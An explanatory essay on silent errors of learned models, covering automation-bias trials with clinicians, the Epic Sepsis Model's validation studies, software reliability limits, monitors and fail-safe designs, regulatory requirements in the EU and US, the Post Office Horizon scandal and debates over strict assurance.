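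A person reviewing a model's outputs can make the same errors as the model. A doctor who reads 95% of scans correctly can expect to catch 95 of the model's 100 errors only if the scans the model misreads are no harder for the doctor than other scans. If the doctor would misread 60% of them, the review catches 40. The malignant skin lesions that Bungert and colleagues described looked benign, so they might mislead a person as well as the model.

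Reviewers can also turn right outputs into wrong ones. If they wrongly overrule one in 1,000 of the 989,010 right outputs, they add 989 errors, far more than the 100 they could remove. A reviewer who catches 80 silent errors lowers the total only by wrongly overruling fewer than about one right output in 12,400. (This counts all errors as equally bad. An unnecessary biopsy does less harm than a missed cancer, so a review that adds errors may still be worthwhile.)

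### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software. Experimenters measure it by giving people wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake on their own, so a good experiment also needs cases without advice.

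Appropriate reliance means following the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything follows all the right outputs but rejects none of the wrong ones, and someone who ignores the model does the reverse. Let a be a user's accuracy when the model is right, b the user's accuracy when it is wrong, and r the model's error rate. The user's overall accuracy is then

(1 − r) · a + r · b.

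If the same person has accuracy u without help, and a is larger than b, the model improves their accuracy when r is below (a − u)/(a − b). A user with strong automation bias has a low b, but can still do better with the model if it is rarely wrong.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured a and b by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the experimenters had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

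| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. They followed wrong suggestions less often than the other readers did but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

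These figures do not show whether the radiologists would have done better alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly without help. By the formula above, the suggestions would improve their accuracy only if fewer than about 16% were wrong, and in the second set 30% were. If 5% were wrong, the readers would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly. This assumes that they would treat each suggestion the same way at a lower error rate, but they might trust a system more if they had rarely seen it fail, which would reduce b.

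A later experiment tested how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, the kind of error that gives them the least reason to look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. Eye tracking showed that readers were also less likely to fix their gaze on the cancer and looked at it for less time. So wrong advice can affect where people look as well as how they interpret what they see.

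Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI markings and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Unlike the mammogram study, this one also tested readers without AI, but 30 readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to false markings.

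### Doctors with wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left these errors out for the other half.

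Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others (a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The 14-point average difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the six recommendations were unaltered in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

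Students may be more vulnerable. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

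### Are people better off without the model?

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to wrong advice. To measure whether a model helps overall, researchers have to compare people who use its ordinary answers with people who work without it. The results of these trials are more favourable to AI.

NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five complex cases based on real patients. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources did significantly better than those who had only conventional resources. In another randomised trial, 70 clinicians used a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. Accuracy was 82% to 85% with the system and 75% with conventional resources.

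Access to a good model does not always improve doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed up to six cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors must have failed to obtain or accept good answers from the model, which is the opposite of automation bias.

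In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, members of the public had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group with more traditional tools. The models often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people had trouble telling them apart. The models' answers also changed a great deal with the user's wording.

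The two kinds of trial are consistent with each other. The planted errors affected 30% of the suggestions in the second set of mammograms and half of the recommendations in the ChatGPT trial. If a deployed model is wrong much less often, people can gain more from its right answers than they lose from its wrong ones, although the patients who receive the wrong answers do not share in that gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more to attend to.

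### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's electronic record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites Epic's chief executive as saying that the company's records software serves 54% of patients in the United States.

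The sepsis model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. An alert means the model predicts that the patient may be developing sepsis, not that the model may be wrong. If the score stays below the threshold for a patient who is developing sepsis, staff receive no alert, so the missed case is a silent wrong output.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows (the cells for stays without sepsis follow by subtraction):

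| | No alert | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 29,775 | 6,128 | 35,903 |
| Sepsis | **1,709** | 843 | 2,552 |
| Total | 31,484 | 6,971 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The lack of an alert gave little reassurance, since sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the stays without one, compared with 6.6% of all stays.

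The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Chance would be 50%. Epic had reported a substantially better AUC. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whose treatment an alert might have changed. That is about one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

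Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

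The last point is fair, because a second reader is useful for the cases that the first one misses. The argument about thresholds is weaker. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one can't reduce the number of missed cases. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

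Results elsewhere varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A model with many errors can still be better than no model. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports on a study from MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, in which Epic's sepsis alerts led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment.

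University of Michigan research from 2024 suggested a reason for the poor results. The model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they had received treatment. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so the score could depend on whether a doctor was already suspicious. A model like this makes the same errors as the doctors it is meant to help, so it helps least with the patients they overlook.

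Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train it on their own data, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a spokesperson as saying that doctors from leading organisations helped Epic choose this definition.

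In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was higher than the old version's in all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

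The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours, although silencing repeated alerts would reduce the total. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of all cases there.

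Some missed cases may not be counted. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a miss. The study didn't measure whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

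### Helping users catch errors

**Showing uncertainty.** An error is no longer silent if a warning appears with it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial of such warnings with 72 doctors and six cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

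This trial is the best evidence here for any remedy, but the errors it used may have been easy to flag. The researchers inserted them into the recommendations, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. If all three shared a natural error with ChatGPT, the light could be green despite the error. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which helped.

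Expressing uncertainty in words can have a similar effect. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered correctly more often, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Any such cue helps only if it appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. Showing doctors MedGemma's confidence in its chest X-ray answers would have reassured them about many wrong ones.

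**Giving reasons.** Explanations have so far done poorly at helping people catch wrong outputs. Besides the student trial, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps doctors. After a biased answer from the model, the doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish the effect's size. A wrong answer can come with plausible reasons, and doctors who need the model's help may not easily find the flaw in them.

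People who write down their own answer before seeing the model's can't simply adopt it, and any difference between the two warns them of a possible error. In a trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was 82% when they decided first and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, so deciding first brought no measurable gain. Overall accuracy can't show whether it made them better at rejecting wrong advice, which would matter most where the model is rarely wrong. The method also loses much of the time a model could save, and it doesn't expose errors that the person and the model share.

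**Training with known errors.** The 20-hour course in the ChatGPT trial did not prevent automation bias, and the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course reduced it. General instruction also differs from practice at finding errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. Operators of a learned model could likewise insert known errors into its outputs. If they put an error in one of every 100 outputs, a reviewer would see errors about 100 times as often as in the example at the start of this section. If the reviewer caught 50 of 100 inserted errors, the operator could also estimate the catch rate at about 50%.

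None of the trials described here tested this method on a learned model. The estimate would also be accurate only if the inserted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. If all the inserted errors were obvious, the reviewers in the earlier example would appear to catch 90% of errors even though they miss 90% of the subtle ones.

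## What do regulators and safety engineers require of models that can fail silently?

Because human reviewers miss many silent errors, safety engineers try to design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm. They start from the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for a particular use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that this level depends on the circumstances. For example, the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline could impose on its passengers.

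### Failures per hour and failures per demand

Engineers turn the tolerable risk into a target for each part of the system. A part that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight control, gets a maximum number of failures per hour. A part that acts only in an emergency, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, gets a maximum probability of failing when it has to act, called the probability of failure on demand.

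The reactor target below comes from *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The others come from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

| System | Target |
|---|---|
| Protection software of the Sizewell B reactor | 1 failure per 1,000 demands |
| A key US air traffic control computer | Out of service for less than 3 seconds a year |
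| Airliners, catastrophic failure conditions | Fewer than 1 per billion hours |
| A safety processor for urban trains | Fewer than 1 failure per trillion hours |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a fleet of aircraft accumulates hours quickly. A thousand aircraft, each flying a little over 3,000 hours a year, fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one failure in that time is about 10%. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini consider the target reasonable.

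### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, testers need 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to confirm the reactor target with 95% confidence, which is feasible. For the airliner target, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies of the system running day and night about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a target of one failure per billion flights of ten hours each. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

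Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean record should lead people to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failures is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another ten hours without one is 99%. The chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours and only 0.1% for another million. Anyone who believes after such a test that the system will last another million hours must already have believed it before the test, for other reasons.

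Developers also fix the faults that testing reveals, but the most frequent faults show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement from such fixes using data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

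Faster testing helps if the system receives few inputs. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that gets one input a day would take just over a year to test if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system gets about ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take over a million years. Testers also need to know the right answer for every input, and working it out often takes longer than running the program.

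### What follows for learned parts

Aviation authorities have dealt with silent software failures partly by regulating how software is developed instead of setting a numerical limit on its failure rate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the target of one failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. Standards such as DO-178C prescribe how developers specify, review and test their code, so that they can trace each part of the program to a written requirement. The individual parameters of a learned model have no such requirements. According to the National Academies, most of the accumulated knowledge about preventing software faults therefore doesn't apply to learned models, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of them.

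The National Academies illustrate the gap by comparing an image classifier's accuracy of 97% with an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per photograph and the second is usually per hour. At ten pictures a second, a classifier with a 3% error rate would make 1,080 errors an hour. A car could ignore most of them if it classified the neighbouring pictures correctly, but errors on successive pictures of the same unfamiliar object are likely to occur together. The car would still have to prevent nearly all of the errors from causing harm.

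Retraining can change every parameter of a model, so the old version's hours of faultless use are weak evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a fix to an ordinary program can introduce a new fault of any size, so people can't assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one.

### Three versions are less reliable than the arithmetic suggests

If one program can't reach the target, engineers can write three and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each program is wrong on any input with probability p. The vote fails if at least two are wrong on the same input, which has a probability of about 3p² if their errors are independent. With p = 10⁻⁶ and one input per second, Butler and Finelli calculate that each program fails about once in 280 hours and the vote fails about once in 100 million hours.

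Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence allows. Several versions still did better than one, but by much less than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, which is also true for human reviewers.

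Testing whether two versions fail independently runs into the same difficulty as before, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch them for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure.

Learned models trained on the same data, such as the members of an ensemble, are even less likely to be independent because they share the gaps in that data.

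### Designs that allow for wrong outputs

Engineers can accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and add components that limit the consequences. How well this works depends on whether those components have information the model lacks or ignores.

A trusted monitor checks what the system does and takes control if it becomes dangerous. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems with learned parts, a model controls a train's speed while a separate sensor measures how far the train leans. If it leans too far in a curve, a simple controller applies the brakes. The controller works without information about the right speed, and engineers can make it small enough to verify formally. It corrects every speed error that makes the train lean early enough for the brakes to work. It can't prevent a collision with an obstacle that the model failed to detect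 on a straight track, because the train doesn't lean as it approaches.

Further training can make a model's monitor less effective. Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous errors and its monitor catches 90. If training removes 85 of the errors that the monitor would have caught and none of the others, 15 errors remain and the monitor catches only 5. Ten errors go uncaught both before and after training, so the system is no safer, although the model makes far fewer mistakes. Testers therefore have to measure the model and monitor together after each update.

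Limits on inputs keep a model within its operational domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. The National Academies describe a driving system for motorways in daylight and good weather. The system could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for darkness or fog. These limits prevent errors that occur only at night or on country roads, but not errors on a clear motorway, such as failing to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle. If a learned model checks for fog, it can also miss it, and the car then drives on in conditions it can't handle.

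A second channel measures the same thing in a different way. Radar can detect an obstacle that a camera misses in poor light, and pressure sensors in a train door can detect a trapped passenger when the camera system fails. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear scenes. If the train brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle and their errors are independent, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of clear scenes. The second channel doesn't help if neither sensor can detect the obstacle, or if both detect it but a shared program misclassifies it.

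Systems use safe default actions when there is reason to doubt an output. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues study classifiers that withhold suspect answers and leave the rest of the system to respond. A default action can prevent harm from the errors a classifier withholds, but not from those it fails to flag.

The right default depends on the vehicle and the situation. A train can usually stop, but Zoppi and colleagues point out that an aircraft can't, so its designers need a backup that keeps it flying. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead could slow down and take more pictures, as the National Academies suggest, which is less disruptive than an emergency stop if the object is harmless.

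People are often relied on to catch a model's errors, but experiments on human oversight give little reason to expect them to catch errors that look normal. *Planning for Mistakes* adds that users who are frequently asked for confirmation learn to dismiss the requests.

### The National Academies study

The committee blames the gap partly on differences between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, says that the researchers usually care about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers make a system safe by restricting where it may operate, while machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere.

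The National Academies conclude that learned parts must keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. They want engineers to build systems that reach this level even though the learned parts can't, and they don't expect better models alone to be enough.

The study sets out findings and a research agenda instead of numbered recommendations. It calls for:

- data collected to cover the conditions of use, and tools to specify what those data must contain
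- models that report their uncertainty for each input and recognise inputs outside their competence
- a continuing process that detects new kinds of object or event, collects examples, retrains the model and tests it again
- tests and safety limits for particular tasks, because general accuracy scores are not enough
- independent investigation of accidents and near misses, followed by compulsory upgrades to systems already in use.

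The second request is the hardest to meet. The committee wants low reported uncertainty to guarantee high accuracy on that input, but no useful method can do this for every input without assumptions about the data. The National Academies acknowledge a related limit. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs assume that the training data varied in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check this before the system is in use. If the training objects never differed in some respect, the network may not have learned to represent that difference, in which case its novelty detector can't flag it.

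The National Academies committee also wants to require manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, with a review of their plans similar to the ethical review of experiments on people. At present, developers can release a product and regulators investigate after accidents. The study describes practice at the end of 2024 and covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, but not chatbots.

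### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some that screen job applicants or form part of regulated products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions, along with how it was measured. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example by having backups. A provider can therefore report an excellent average and comply with the accuracy rule even if the model is badly wrong on a few inputs, though other duties, such as risk management, may require the provider to deal with those errors.

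Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. They should also be aware of the danger of automation bias. The article doesn't require an alarm on doubtful outputs or specify how an overseer should notice a wrong output that looks normal. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but this won't catch an error if both people make the same mistake as the model.

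These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars mostly fall outside Articles 14 and 15, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and issues guidance that is not legally binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients. Reporting by group can expose an error that an overall average hides, if someone has defined the group. The draft also recommends testing how users interpret outputs and planning how to monitor performance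 after release. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a maker agree in advance with the FDA on how it will update a model and test each update.

The National Academies observe that AI products for medical imaging commonly advise a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. But safety engineers usually want a system to be safe without relying on a person to correct it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest towards addressing silent errors. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the operational domain, show that the training data cover it, build in checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and provide an indication of confidence in the output. In November 2025, it published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of machine learning in aviation, which covers systems that assist people or work with them but not more autonomous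 ones.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-case behaviour | Alarms | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required and declared, with no fixed minimum | General duty of resilience, no limit on the largest error | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Required |
| FDA guidance | Recommended, including by patient group | No general limit | Recommends clear information for users | Recommended |
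| EASA concept paper | Requested | Performance across the operational domain | Input and output checks, indication of confidence | Requested |

Regulators and safety engineers do not require proof that every output is right. Aviation regulators come closest to a worst-case requirement because they can restrict where a system operates, which is harder to do for a chatbot that accepts any text.

### Silent errors as evidence in court

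Courts also have to decide whether to trust an output that came with no warning. In England and Wales, they presume a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a law required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working correctly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose.

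Horizon, ordinary accounting software that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, sometimes reported that money was missing from branches when it was not. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible for these shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

To challenge the presumption, defendants needed evidence of a fault, but the branch accounts showed a precise figure and no error message. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have revealed the bugs. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls and that its earlier version had not been robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

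In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested treating records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from those that a device captures, such as photographs and text messages. The consultation closed that April and did not change the law.

A defendant might find it even harder to challenge a learned model. Experts could eventually trace Horizon's false shortfalls to particular bugs. A learned model can be wrong on an input even when all its code works as intended, so proof that the software was working properly would be weak evidence that the output was right. Tests on similar inputs would be more useful, but the model's owner is usually in the best position to run them.

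### Does strict assurance cost lives?

Strict requirements can delay a system that would have saved lives. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for surgery, where people make so many mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, as well as perform operations that no surgeon could. Requiring such a robot to fail no more than once in a billion hours would protect patients from its errors but leave them exposed to surgeons' more frequent ones. The National Academies likewise warn that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications will sharply limit the technology's productive impact.

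In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, early introduction saved more lives, partly because the cars improved with use. If drivers kill 40,000 people a year and cars that are 10% safer could replace them all at once, each year of delay would mean 4,000 more deaths.

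The argument holds only if someone knows the cars are 10% safer. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, showing this improvement with 95% confidence from deaths alone takes about 27 billion miles of driving. (Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 270 deaths, and a difference of 27 is just large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.) Injuries and minor crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but a system could have fewer minor crashes and still cause more deaths. If the cars are actually 10% more dangerous, introducing them everywhere would cause 4,000 more deaths a year until somebody notices.

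Failures of learned systems can also be more concentrated than those of people, because thousands of cars with the same model can make the same mistake in the same week, for example after a faulty update. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a railway obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate but consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users. It could reduce total deaths while making the railway more dangerous for wheelchair users.

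Defenders of strict rules can point to aviation's safety record. In 2022, according to figures cited by the National Academies, a person could have taken one commercial jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before expecting a fatal accident. Strict assurance is therefore compatible with a large and useful industry, though the accident rate doesn't measure how many lives some safety device might have saved if it had been introduced earlier. Aircraft makers could also build on decades of small changes to proven designs.

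The case for strictness is strongest where the existing system is already very safe, as in aviation, because a new component can make it only slightly safer but could make it much more dangerous. The case is weaker where people now die for lack of a good alternative. Regulators can also release a system in stages. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a million hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another million without one, so a fleet could grow roughly in proportion to its failure-free hours. Each stage would expose some people to errors that testing had missed, but fewer people than a full release would, provided that someone finds and reports the silent errors.
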